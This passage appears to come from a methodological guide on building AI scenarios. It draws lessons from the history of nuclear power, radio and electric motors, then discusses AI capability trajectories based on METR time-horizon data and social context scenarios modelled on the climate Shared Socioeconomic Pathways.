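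Researchers disagree about how much the cost of French reactors rose. Grubler found that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors. The journal version of his study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls this negative learning by doing. French officials were not alarmed at the time, because costs elsewhere were rising faster. In the worst cases, especially the United States, they rose by 10 to 15 percent a year in real terms, enough to multiply the cost of a plant by 2.6 to 4 in ten years. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used figures that the French national audit office released in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the French increase. They agree that bigger reactors cost more, but found that costs fell as more reactors of the same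 size and type were built.

The building times above fit that reading fairly well, since they barely changed across the thirty-four smallest reactors and rose sharply with each new design. But France and America alone are too narrow a basis for generalising. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that the main cost studies cover only these two countries and less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, the institute, which favours nuclear power, describes a dataset that adds Germany, Japan, India and South Korea and covers almost 60 percent of plants. It shows much milder cost increases in many places and some declines. If that is right, rising costs depend partly on the setting too. The cost record also complicates Cowan's account, because light water kept its lead in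 countries where experience was not making it cheaper. Familiarity and an established supply industry may have mattered more than falling prices.

### Austria, Germany and Japan

Austria finished a reactor and never switched it on. State-owned utilities started building a light-water plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it, but as opposition grew he put the question to a referendum in November 1978, hinting that he might resign if he lost. Some voters who didn't object to the plant apparently voted no to oppose him. The plant was rejected by 50.5 percent of voters, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Austria could do without the plant because its rivers supplied most of its electricity. The Three Mile Island accident, four months after the vote, made a reversal much less likely. If one percent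 of voters had switched sides, Austria would probably have entered the 1980s with a working reactor.

Opponents had more places to intervene in West Germany than in France. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, a court halted the work the next month, and the utility never built the reactor. Other reactors went ahead, the last of which started up in 1989. A coalition that included the Green Party passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and the last three in April 2023.

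Japan, where the accident happened, did not ban nuclear power. Its 54 reactors had supplied over a quarter of its electricity, but all of them had stopped by May 2012. Since 2015 utilities have restarted some, each after the regulator approved it and, by custom, the local governor agreed. Courts have also intervened, as in 2016, when a district court ordered a running reactor at Takahama to shut down. Green counts 18 reactors still in long-term outage in mid-2026.

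Distance from the accident therefore doesn't explain the two responses. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and has no power lines to its neighbours, so every idle reactor meant importing more gas and coal. Germany had its own coal, power lines to neighbouring countries and a phase-out law it could return to. These decisions can also change. Taiwan completed its phase-out in 2025 and has since taken steps towards a possible reversal, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

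### Radio and electric motors

National histories leave a lot of room for argument about causes. In two other cases, researchers have been able to measure more.

In Germany, control of the radio changed within days. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares how support for the Nazi party changed in areas with better and worse access to radio. People who owned radios tended to be richer and to live in towns, so simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading. The paper instead estimates signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain the signal crossed, which had little to do with local politics.

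The Nazis' national vote share rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930. After the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news on the radio, the party grew more slowly in areas with radio access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his supporters took over the broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, in which the Nazis won 43.9 percent, five weeks of their propaganda had reversed the effect of radio access, although the transmitters and receivers were essentially the same as the year before.

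Adena and colleagues also found that broadcasts of anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. A prediction based only on the average effect would have been wrong for both kinds of place.

The setting delayed the effects of electric motors. They were driving factory machines by about 1883 but still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first owners replaced the engine with an electric one and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The larger gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and run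 only the ones they needed. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930.

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that old factories slowed the change because it did not pay to scrap serviceable plants designed for water and steam power (quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Electric motors did not reach the halfway mark until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new electric factory. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s, so an explanation from any one industry is unlikely. But other changes also affected all of industry in those years. For example, immigration fell and wages rose, which gave owners another reason to save labour. The productivity figures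 alone can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the motors.

### What comparing countries can prove

One well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim that a technology must lead to a certain result. Austria paid for a reactor at Zwentendorf but never used it, so a country won't necessarily use a reactor it has paid for. Dates can also rule out causes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain why American reactor plans were cancelled in 1975.

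It is much harder to show which feature of a country produced its result. Each of the four features writers mention most often has a case that doesn't fit.

| Feature of the setting | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on imported energy favours nuclear power | France, Japan | Denmark got about nine-tenths of its energy from imported oil in 1973 and rejected nuclear power in 1985 |
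| Central planning favours it | France | Austria's state-owned utilities built Zwentendorf |
| Courts and referendums work against it | Austria, West Germany at Wyhl | Swiss voters turned down a faster phase-out in 2016 |
| Accidents elsewhere work against it | Italy after Chernobyl, Germany after Fukushima | France went on running its reactors after all three major accidents |

The features probably work in combination. French import dependence mattered because one state company could act on it, and an accident abroad seems to matter most where opponents can already use a court, a ballot or a coalition partner. This hypothesis is reasonable, but five countries are too few to test it. Even if each feature is simply present or absent, four features allow sixteen combinations, most of which have no example among the five. The countries also differ in income, geography and much else that the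 table omits.

These countries' experiences were also not independent of each other. France built an American reactor under an American licence, and Germany closed plants because of an accident in Japan. If Westinghouse's design had failed badly in the 1960s, it would have set back several national programmes at once. The radio study avoids most of these problems because it compares many places in one country, under one government, before and after a known date. But it can only show how much difference better reception made inside Germany, not what Germany would have been like without radio or whether French listeners would have responded in the same way.

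Scenario writers can use this evidence to help choose which features of a society to vary, but it is too weak to support probabilities or a rule such as "centralised countries adopt faster".

### From a case to a list of variables

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Washington in June 2024 that added history to an exercise about the future. RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to present decisions, invited twelve people, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The participants used backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that could lead there. Each of two groups received a story set in 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish, and spent the morning explaining how the world got there. Over lunch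 the organisers presented three historical cases, covering machines that replaced workers, electricity and investment bubbles, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The groups then revised their paths to 2045.

In the morning, participants mostly questioned the stories' assumptions. In the afternoon, they discussed broader changes, such as whether twentieth-century institutions would need rebuilding. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did no formal evaluation, and both groups heard the cases. People may also think more broadly after a morning's practice and a break. The cases did not settle arguments about causes. Some participants thought regulation had stopped innovation on the railways, and others blamed the unions.

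A group that wants variables from a case can borrow the order of that day and add some checks:

1. Draft a list of what matters in the society before anyone presents the history, and keep the draft.
2. Choose two cases with similar technology and different results, such as the French and American reactors of 1974.
3. Mark each point at which somebody could have stopped the technology or sped it up, and write down who it was and what let them do it.
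4. Turn each answer into a variable with at least two states, worded without the technology or the result. "France was pro-nuclear" only restates the outcome. "One state company buys all power stations, or dozens of private companies do" can describe any country.
5. Check that the supposed cause came before its effect.
6. Look for a case that ought to fit and doesn't, as Denmark does for energy imports. Then drop the variable or write down what else it needs.
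7. Revise the first draft and compare the two lists. If they are the same, the history added nothing, and the group should try a less familiar case.

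## Writing the AI capability trajectories

Nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do even four years ahead, so a planner has to write several capability paths before combining any of them with a social context. By contrast, a planner in 1974 knew roughly what a light-water reactor would be able to do ten years later.

### What a trajectory has to state

A usable trajectory specifies which tasks AI systems can do, how often they succeed, how far they get without human help, how many kinds of work they cover, what the work costs and what limits further progress. It also specifies whose systems it describes, since developers may have stronger models than the ones they sell. "AI becomes very advanced by 2035" is too vague because two readers can agree with it while imagining different capabilities.

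For the university in the earlier example, one trajectory might read: *By 2030, a program given everything two departments have published can propose ten joint projects, eight of which researchers from both departments judge worth starting. Nobody has to choose the papers for it. It works for any two fields with a large published literature, but not with raw laboratory data. A run costs 100 euros. The main limit is getting publishers' permission to use their journals.* The numbers are invented, but someone could check each one in 2030. The trajectory does not cover whether any department uses the program.

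Scenario writers can easily forget cost, which can change fast. In an OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report that the cost of matching GPT-3.5's score on a language test fell 280-fold from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, a job that cost $10,000 in 2022 would have cost about $36 in 2024.

Capability trajectories also often include assumptions about adoption. In the lowest of the Government Office for Science's three trajectories, AI systems are "now writing nearly all code", which depends on what programmers and their employers choose to do. In the middle one, AI "has garnered trust", so a group that combined it with a society that distrusts AI would start with a contradictory scenario. Replacing these phrases with "can write almost any program that a professional could specify" and "makes a serious error in fewer than one task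 in a hundred" would limit the trajectories to capability.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The trend that scenario writers use most is in the "time horizon" of AI agents, measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

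Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the procedure. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. By March 2026 the set had grown to about 230 tasks in some 80 families, each attempt counting simply as a pass or a fail, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). One way to write such a curve is

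p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, h was 137 minutes, and the model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of 26 minutes. Putting those numbers into the formula gives b of about 0.83. The same curve then predicts success on 23 percent of ten-hour tasks, and 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. That last figure stretches the curve a long way and nobody should take it literally. Still, a bank that needs 99 percent reliability learns little from hearing that AI can do two-hour tasks.

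The horizon varies widely between kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues list 2025 horizons of about twelve hours for graduate-level science questions and under two minutes for operating a computer by sight. The horizon was doubling every seven months for software but only every twenty months for self-driving cars. The tasks also have clearer instructions and more definite right answers than most jobs.

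### How fast AI is improving

The software horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. It therefore doubled roughly every three months, although a comparison of just two models can mislead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that growth has risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. These recent doubling times are all well below the seven months that many scenario writers still use.

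The measure is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is near the limit of what the tasks can measure. In September 2026, the newest point on the chart in Poleg's *The Task Horizon* was still from April. A flat line after April would therefore not be evidence of whether progress had stopped.

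The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A measure that is running out of tasks may not show whether growth has slowed.

### Four paths from one trend

Hobbs and colleagues begin with the 137 minutes of 2025 and extend it by four different rules.

| Path | Rule for software tasks | Length in mid-2030 | What people still do | Past parallel |
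|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Write detailed instructions, supply context, check the work | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | Define the task clearly and review important decisions | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | Set the direction and the limits | Moore's law |
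| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | More than a month | Work with AI systems that pursue and revise broad goals | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Any group can repeat the arithmetic with newer figures. On the slowing path, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in total, and the fifth takes another 20 months. Mid-2030 falls between the fourth and fifth doublings. On the continuing path, eight doublings fit into the same period, which multiplies 137 minutes by 256.

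A "day" in these results means 24 hours of human work, so 24 days is about 580 hours, or three and a half months in an ordinary job. The continuing path therefore includes longer tasks than its written summary suggests, since the summary describes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

Under the accelerating rule, the series 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 and so on never adds up to more than 70 months, so task length would become infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at a task length of one month because they doubt that the measure means much beyond that, and they call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". A group that uses such a rule should use it to draw a steep line, not to explain how AI improves.

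The paths rest mainly on published research and interviews, with task length only as a supplement. Each path also includes scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level, for nine abilities that range from language and creativity to handling objects. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all of them. On the continuing path they reach 4 on most by 2030, but only 3 on social interaction, physical manipulation and robotics. Each path has two variants. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, systems keep improving at most things but still cannot learn much on the job. The variants let a group explore uneven progress without writing a new path for every combination of strengths and weaknesses.

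### Bottlenecks and expert judgement

A growth rule describes the shape of a path but doesn't explain it, so a group can look for an explanation in the inputs to AI development. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together these amount to about three and a half doublings of effective computing power a year. At the seven-month pace, task length doubles about 1.7 times a year, or once for every two doublings of effective computing power.

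If computing power per model stopped growing while algorithms kept improving, and the same relationship held, task length would double every 16 months and reach about 25 hours in mid-2030, half the figure on the slowing path. The calculation treats a correlation as a cause, and it could overestimate progress, since researchers may need ever larger computers to find better algorithms. But it links the path to a cause that people can debate and monitor.

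Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that computing power can keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, when electricity would probably become the tightest limit. The largest training run might then need 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. A slow path before 2030 therefore needs another cause, such as investors pulling out.

Economic models can produce many such paths quickly. Users of *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, can change how much computing it takes to automate every task, or how fast hardware and software become more efficient, and see the resulting path. The model calculates the share of tasks automated directly from computing power. Planners who use its curves should treat that share as what AI could do, and estimate separately how much of that work people would hand over to it.

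Experts are most useful on questions where no trend line exists, such as whether AI systems will learn to negotiate or to notice their own mistakes. It helps to ask them what would have to happen for each path to occur and which abilities would lag behind, because asking only which path is most likely leaves out most of what they know. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected capability levels like those on the slowing and continuing paths, but all of them considered a wide range plausible, and the paper gives no probabilities.

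Agreement between published sets of trajectories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sets may not have been written independently. The British and OECD trajectories share several phrases, and the Government Office for Science thanks Hobbs among its outside advisers.

### When the lowest path falls below the present

The OECD paper was published in February 2026 and used evidence up to October 2025. Its lowest path was already out of date on publication. In that path, progress stalls and AI can handle only four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR's figure for February 2026 was twelve hours. Even the accelerating path would not have reached twelve hours until around the end of 2026. METR had changed its tasks in January, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

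The British set, published in June 2026, has no stalled path. Its capability scale runs from 1 to 5, and the Government Office for Science states that even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. From this scale and its evidence the team drew three trajectories for 2030:

- AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and handles jobs in fields such as software that would take an expert days.
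- AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and handles jobs in such fields that could take an expert a month or longer.
- AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time.

At the bottom of the scale, AI systems support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". That limit was already open to doubt when the set appeared. Four months earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had written that AI systems had autonomously produced better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. The Government Office for Science itself counts at least one case of AI enabling a moderate breakthrough in AI research. Whether any of these counts as driving a breakthrough depends on how large a breakthrough has to be, which the scale doesn't specify.

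The British clause rules out much less than it appears to if "breakthroughs" means breakthroughs across science, with algorithms as a special case because a computer can test them. The wording could be defended on that reading, since the lowest trajectory does allow AI to outperform experts where answers are easy to check and includes optimisation as an example. But the text should then state where the limit lies.

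Other parts of the lowest trajectory could hold in 2030 even if this one does not. Robots might remain confined to factories, and AI systems might still forget what they learn after deployment. The trajectory groups many abilities into one level, but these abilities have not advanced at the same pace. If one clause proves false, a reader can't tell whether the world has departed from the trajectory or the clause was badly chosen.

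This matters for decisions because two of the five British scenarios use the lowest trajectory. Suppose a research council is deciding whether to set aside money for running AI on open problems. In both of those scenarios AI only assists scientists until 2030, so waiting looks safe. But if AI can already do part of what the clause seems to rule out, the council may miss results by waiting. The health department avoided this problem when it adapted the scenarios, because it assumed high capability and used only the three with higher trajectories, but it then couldn't test its plans against slow progress.

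A better rule is to check the lowest path against current systems each time someone uses it. For each clause, the group asks whether any system has already done what the clause rules out. If one has, the clause has to change, because developers rarely lose an ability. Loss of access belongs in the context scenario. For a stalled path, "no better than the best systems on the day of the workshop" is safer than a fixed number of hours.

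Checking is only possible if the wording allows it. The lowest path in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, called "Plateau", has models that by 2026 still fumble basic reasoning tasks. The date is helpful, but someone can always find a silly mistake, so no amount of progress would clearly prove the sentence wrong. Levels work better when they describe results that an outsider could confirm. For scientific research, they might look like this:

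| Level | Result that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Lowest | AI proves some open theorems that people have stated precisely, but people choose the problems |
| Middle | AI chooses a question in a field, completes the study, and specialists judge half of these studies worth publishing |
| Highest | AI does the same in every field, including running the laboratory work, for less than a human team would cost |

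These levels will go out of date as well, but at least people will be able to tell when they do.

### Why technical paradigms separate futures poorly

Virmajoki and Laakkonen organise AI's possible directions differently, by the ideas on which the technology is based. They list four paradigms:

- Neural networks learn patterns from past data, loosely as a brain does. The example is a 1993 study that predicted the properties of chemicals.
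- Genetic modelling borrows from natural selection to improve solutions, with a study of brain tumours in mice as the example.
- Genealogical modelling follows how populations adapt over long periods, and the example is a paper on reconstructing species' family trees from their genes.
- Physical modelling treats AI as a self-organising system and builds in the laws of physics. The example is a review of machine learning guided by physics.

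A list like this can remind a group that today's dominant method may not last. It is a poor way to divide futures, though, because a paradigm describes how people build a system, not what the system can do. Neural networks are used in both the 1993 chemistry program and today's large language models. A scenario called "neural networks prevail" could therefore fit any of the OECD's four paths, so it would be no use to a university or a ministry.

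The categories also overlap. A neural network whose predictions must obey the laws of physics fits two of them, as does an evolutionary search that uses a language model to propose candidates. The examples for the genetic and genealogical paradigms make the categories harder to understand because they are mainly studies of biology, not of new kinds of AI. In their own university example, Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't use the four paradigms and instead ask whether advanced clustering software exists, which is a difference in capability.

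Paradigms can help explain a path. If progress stalls because current designs have reached their limits, a new design could end the stall suddenly. The Government Office for Science says this could happen after 2030 and warns that slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to a surprise. A group could include such a change in its lowest path as a possible turning point, and still define the path by what AI systems can do before and after it.

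## Writing the scenarios of society

Once the capability trajectories are ready, the group writes its context scenarios, the societies that AI might enter.

### Choosing what differs between the societies

Six features of a society are worth considering for most decisions about AI: relations between states, the state's ability to carry out its plans, economic conditions, public trust, labour institutions, and how concentrated ownership is. Which ones to keep depends on the decision. The university, for example, needs to think about public budgets and foreign partners, but probably not about the retirement age.

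The wording also has to leave AI out, which is harder than it sounds. The Government Office for Science scores its scenarios on capability, adoption, displacement of workers, distribution, cooperation and security. Adoption and displacement already depend on AI, so a group that included them in a context would have decided part of the result before adding any AI. The Centre for Future Generations varies whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete. A group can turn that into a context variable by asking about ownership in general, such as whether a few companies or many own the country's large computing centres.

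With two possible states each, six variables give 64 societies. Three to five is about as many as people can keep in mind, so the group has to choose. These four (invented) societies might suit the university:

| | Open | Divided | Guarded | Strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | Cooperative | Cooperative | Hostile | Hostile |
| State capacity | High | Low | High | Low |
| Economy | Growing | Growing | Stagnant | Stagnant |
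| Public trust | High | Low | High | Low |
| Changes at work | Unions and employers negotiate | Employers decide | Unions and employers negotiate | Employers decide |
| Ownership | Many firms | Few firms | Few firms | Many firms |

Any two of the scenarios differ in at least three rows, so none is a near copy of another. But state capacity, trust and labour institutions always change together. This makes the stories believable, since people tend to trust officials who get things done, but if AI turns out better in Open than in Divided, nobody can tell which of the three was responsible. Giving Guarded a distrustful public would separate trust from the other two, though the writer would then have to explain why people distrust a competent state.

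Groups also tend to write about the same few worlds. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, Carlsen (2024) notes that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fit one of six types: business as usual, economic optimism, reformed markets, regional competition, regional sustainability and global sustainable development. Guarded and Strained both look like regional competition, so the university might replace one of them with a less familiar scenario.

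### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers have the best-developed set of social contexts. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five descriptions of how the world might develop to 2100, each with a story and a set of numbers. The table condenses a summary from *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025).

| Pathway | Story | Economic growth | Education | New technology |
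|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Green growth and human development | High in poorer countries, medium in rich ones | High | Develops fast and spreads fast |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Trends broadly follow their past pattern | Medium, uneven | Medium | Medium, spreads slowly |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Nationalism returns and countries restrict trade | Slow | Low | Develops and spreads slowly |
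| SSP4, Inequality | Some countries and groups pull away from the rest | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | Low, but medium in rich countries | Fast in high-tech sectors, little reaches poorer people |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Energy-intensive growth and open trade | High | High | Develops fast and spreads fast |

Scenario writers usually pick a few driving forces and see what worlds they produce, as climate researchers did for their previous set in 2000. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, started instead with the outcomes they wanted to cover. They drew a square whose axes were how hard it would be for a society to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Then they asked what combinations of population, wealth, institutions and technology would put a society in each corner and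 in the middle. Cutting emissions and adapting are both fairly easy in SSP1 and hard in SSP3. In SSP5 people are rich enough to adapt but depend on fossil fuels, while in SSP4 cutting emissions is easier than protecting the poor from the effects of warming.

Starting from the outcomes keeps a group from writing five vivid worlds in which its problem is equally hard. An AI exercise could start the same way, with one axis for how hard it would be for a society to use AI well and another for how hard it would be to limit the damage from AI.

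Carlsen reports calculated distances between the pathways, which are more refined than a count of the rows that differ. SSP1 and SSP3 are furthest apart at 5.6, and SSP2 and SSP4 are closest at 2.2. A group with time for only four contexts might therefore drop SSP2 or SSP4. But the distances depend on which features the analyst counts. For AI, whether new technology reaches poorer people could matter more than everything SSP2 and SSP4 have in common.

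### Why the pathways leave out climate change

The pathways exclude further climate change and any new climate policy. For instance, they describe wildlife as if further warming did it no harm. O'Neill and colleagues accept that such a future may not be plausible, but they designed the pathways this way so that other researchers could add different amounts of warming, or a carbon tax, to the same society and compare the effects. If a pathway already included harvests lost to warming, researchers who added warming would count those losses twice. O'Neill and colleagues therefore call each description a "pathway" and reserve "scenario" for a pathway combined with climate outcomes and policies.

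They also left out emissions, which modellers calculate later from population, growth and other factors. This was difficult because a society that would emit a lot without any climate policy has a harder job cutting emissions, so the writers had to keep emissions in mind without specifying them. They expected to go back and forth between the pathways and the scenarios researchers built from them. Writers of AI contexts face the same difficulty if they choose societies by how easily AI could do harm there, because they have to imagine the harm and then keep it out of the text.

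### Published contexts or new ones

Reusing a published set saves months of work, lets people compare results across studies, and provides numbers for individual countries. The pathways' writers also didn't have AI in mind, so they can't have shaped the societies to suit a preferred AI scenario. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that does much of the modelling, runs an online explorer of extensions to the pathways. Published extensions cover governance, income inequality, migration and armed conflict, among other topics.

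The drawback is that the pathways cover the world and its large regions over a century, while the university cares about one country until 2037. They also give little detail on some variables that matter for AI. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* finds that participation, accountability and justice are underrepresented in the stories. None of the extensions that Fan and colleagues list covers unions or the ownership of companies.

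A group can also build on published scenarios. *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), describes five societies in 2040. FRA explored its own list of trends within scenarios that the European Commission had published, and brought 35 experts to a workshop. One axis of the scenarios runs from a strong EU to a weak one, and the other from collaborative global relations to hostile ones.

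These scenarios make good material for a debate, but the first, "Europe United in Peace", would be a poor context for testing a proposal for stronger rights, because there the EU has already revised its treaties, rights take priority over profit, and progressive taxation and universal basic services have reduced the concentration of wealth.

The university could combine the two approaches by taking its assumptions about growth and trade from SSP2 and SSP3 and writing its own only for the national funding system, the unions and the rival institutions.

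### When AI could change everything in the context

In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue that AI could affect every driver in the pathways and might soon make the pathways obsolete. If growth, education, trade and government all depend on AI, it is unclear what a 2040 society "without AI" would be.

AI could affect every driver, but that alone doesn't rule out excluding it from the contexts. Climate change also affects growth, health and migration, and the pathways exclude it. AI is harder to exclude because it could change societies much faster, and its effects might be larger than the differences between the contexts. If AI added ten percentage points to growth everywhere, it would hardly matter whether a context had started with 1 percent growth or 3 percent.

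Writing the variables as rules rather than results can reduce the problem. AI could overturn a result such as "Unemployment is 12 percent in 2037". A rule such as "Unions and employers negotiate changes to people's jobs" can be in force when a new system arrives, whatever happens to it afterwards, so scenario writers can include it without forecasting a world without AI.

Another reply is to start every context from today's AI. Each context would state that AI capabilities and use are at their December 2026 levels, and any further change would come from the trajectory the group adds later. This is clearer than excluding AI altogether. The 2026 preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* compares its scenarios with a baseline "without AI impacts" and finds that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 range from 1.4 percent below the baseline to 11 percent above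 it. To interpret those figures, a reader has to know whether the baseline includes the data centres already running.

Holding AI use constant is unrealistic, because firms would keep finding work for present systems for years even if no better ones appeared, much as factories did with electric motors. But if the group lets use grow in the context and again when it adds a trajectory, it counts part of the growth twice. An unrealistic starting point seems the smaller fault, and the pathways have it too.

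A group can also write social contexts that cover only a short period. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* limits its projections of AI progress to 36 months and updates them as events unfold. Population and school systems barely change in three years, so the societies would differ mainly in their elections, recessions and conflicts. But three years is too short for the university's decision, which requires scenarios that extend to 2037.

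For longer decisions, the group can revise its contexts at intervals. The pathways offer a precedent, since researchers began reviewing new population and GDP projections for them in 2023, as IIASA's *ICONICS and IAMC joint webinar Shared Socioeconomic Pathways SSPs update* announced. A review of the whole framework started only in 2026, twelve years after parts of it first appeared. Waiting that long would be far too slow for AI. A yearly revision is more realistic, with an extra one whenever AI systems overtake the lowest trajectory. Results from before and after a revision are not comparable, so the group should number the versions and keep the old ones.

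Carlsen sees three ways forward, which Rylander (2024) reports in *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* Researchers might give up long-term scenarios of society, keep a database of factors to recombine for each purpose, or let AI help write the scenarios. If they gave up the scenarios, people would still have to make long-term decisions, and would probably do so on the unspoken assumption that society stays as it is. The database is more useful, because replacing one outdated factor takes less work than rewriting five stories.

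AI can speed up the writing. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses an AI model to simulate a panel of experts who agree on the factors, their possible states and how they affect one another. But the simulated panel still has to be told how much AI the society already contains.

### Adding digital change to the pathways

The original stories hardly mention digital technology. To fill the gap, Fan and colleagues estimated how digital each country would become in each pathway. They measured this with a United Nations index of e-government that combines telecommunications, education and online public services, and used data for 62 countries from 2003 to 2020. Their model is

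D = α + β₁ × GDP per person + β₂ × population + β₃ × research spending + error

where D is a country's index value in a given year and α is a constant that differs from country to country. The constant absorbs lasting differences such as culture, so the estimates depend on how each country changed over time. An extra 10,000 dollars of GDP per person goes with a rise of about 0.1 on an index that historically runs from 0 to 1. The model explains about 78 percent of the variation, and its projections for 2022, a year they had kept out of the fitting, were within 3 percent of the real values.

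Fan and colleagues then put each pathway's GDP and population figures into the equation, estimating research spending where the pathways had none. The projected world is most digital under SSP5 and least digital under SSP3. In 2050, about 5 percent of the people in the 62 countries live in places with low digital development under SSP5, compared with 45 percent under SSP3. "Low" is a relative label for the lower half of all values projected for 2020 to 2050. In SSP2, Western Europe reaches North America's 2020 level by 2025, and Sub-Saharan Africa only by 2085. Just two countries represent Sub-Saharan Africa, both richer than the regional average, so the real lag could be longer.

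These projections don't answer the objection that AI will change GDP, although Carlsen co-wrote both papers. The equation uses GDP to project digital development, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any effect in the other direction. They also acknowledge that a model fitted to past trends can't capture a breakthrough in AI.

The age of the data is partly an advantage for writing contexts, though. The figures end in 2020, before generative AI came into wide use, so they give a rough idea of the networks, skills and public services that would be in place in each society before AI is introduced. The group should not use them to forecast AI adoption, because it would then be adding AI to a society that already had it.

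### What the revision may change

In February 2026, researchers began the Scenario Evolution Process, a review of the whole framework. According to IIASA, it is meant to bring nature, sustainable development and social equity into the core of the stories. The organisers have not decided how much to change, and the process's *FAQs* allow for anything from an update to entirely new scenarios. The organisers are running a survey and workshops and collecting papers for a special issue of the journal *Futures*. An expert meeting in 2027 will propose the next steps.

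*Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) lists "artificial no-policy/no-impact baselines" among the framework's main problems, yet these baselines are what make the pathways attractive as a model for AI. Governments have had climate policies for years, so a world without them seems less and less useful as a starting point. A context that holds AI at its 2026 level will also become less useful, probably sooner.

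AI is not among the gaps that the Scenario Evolution Process lists. But the organisers are asking whether the stories should include shocks such as pandemics and wars, and whether a society should be able to switch from one pathway to another after a crisis. Switching would be useful for AI scenarios, because a group could start a society in SSP2 and move it to SSP4 if a few firms came to own most of the productive machines, instead of choosing between the two pathways in advance.

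## Deciding when the technology arrives

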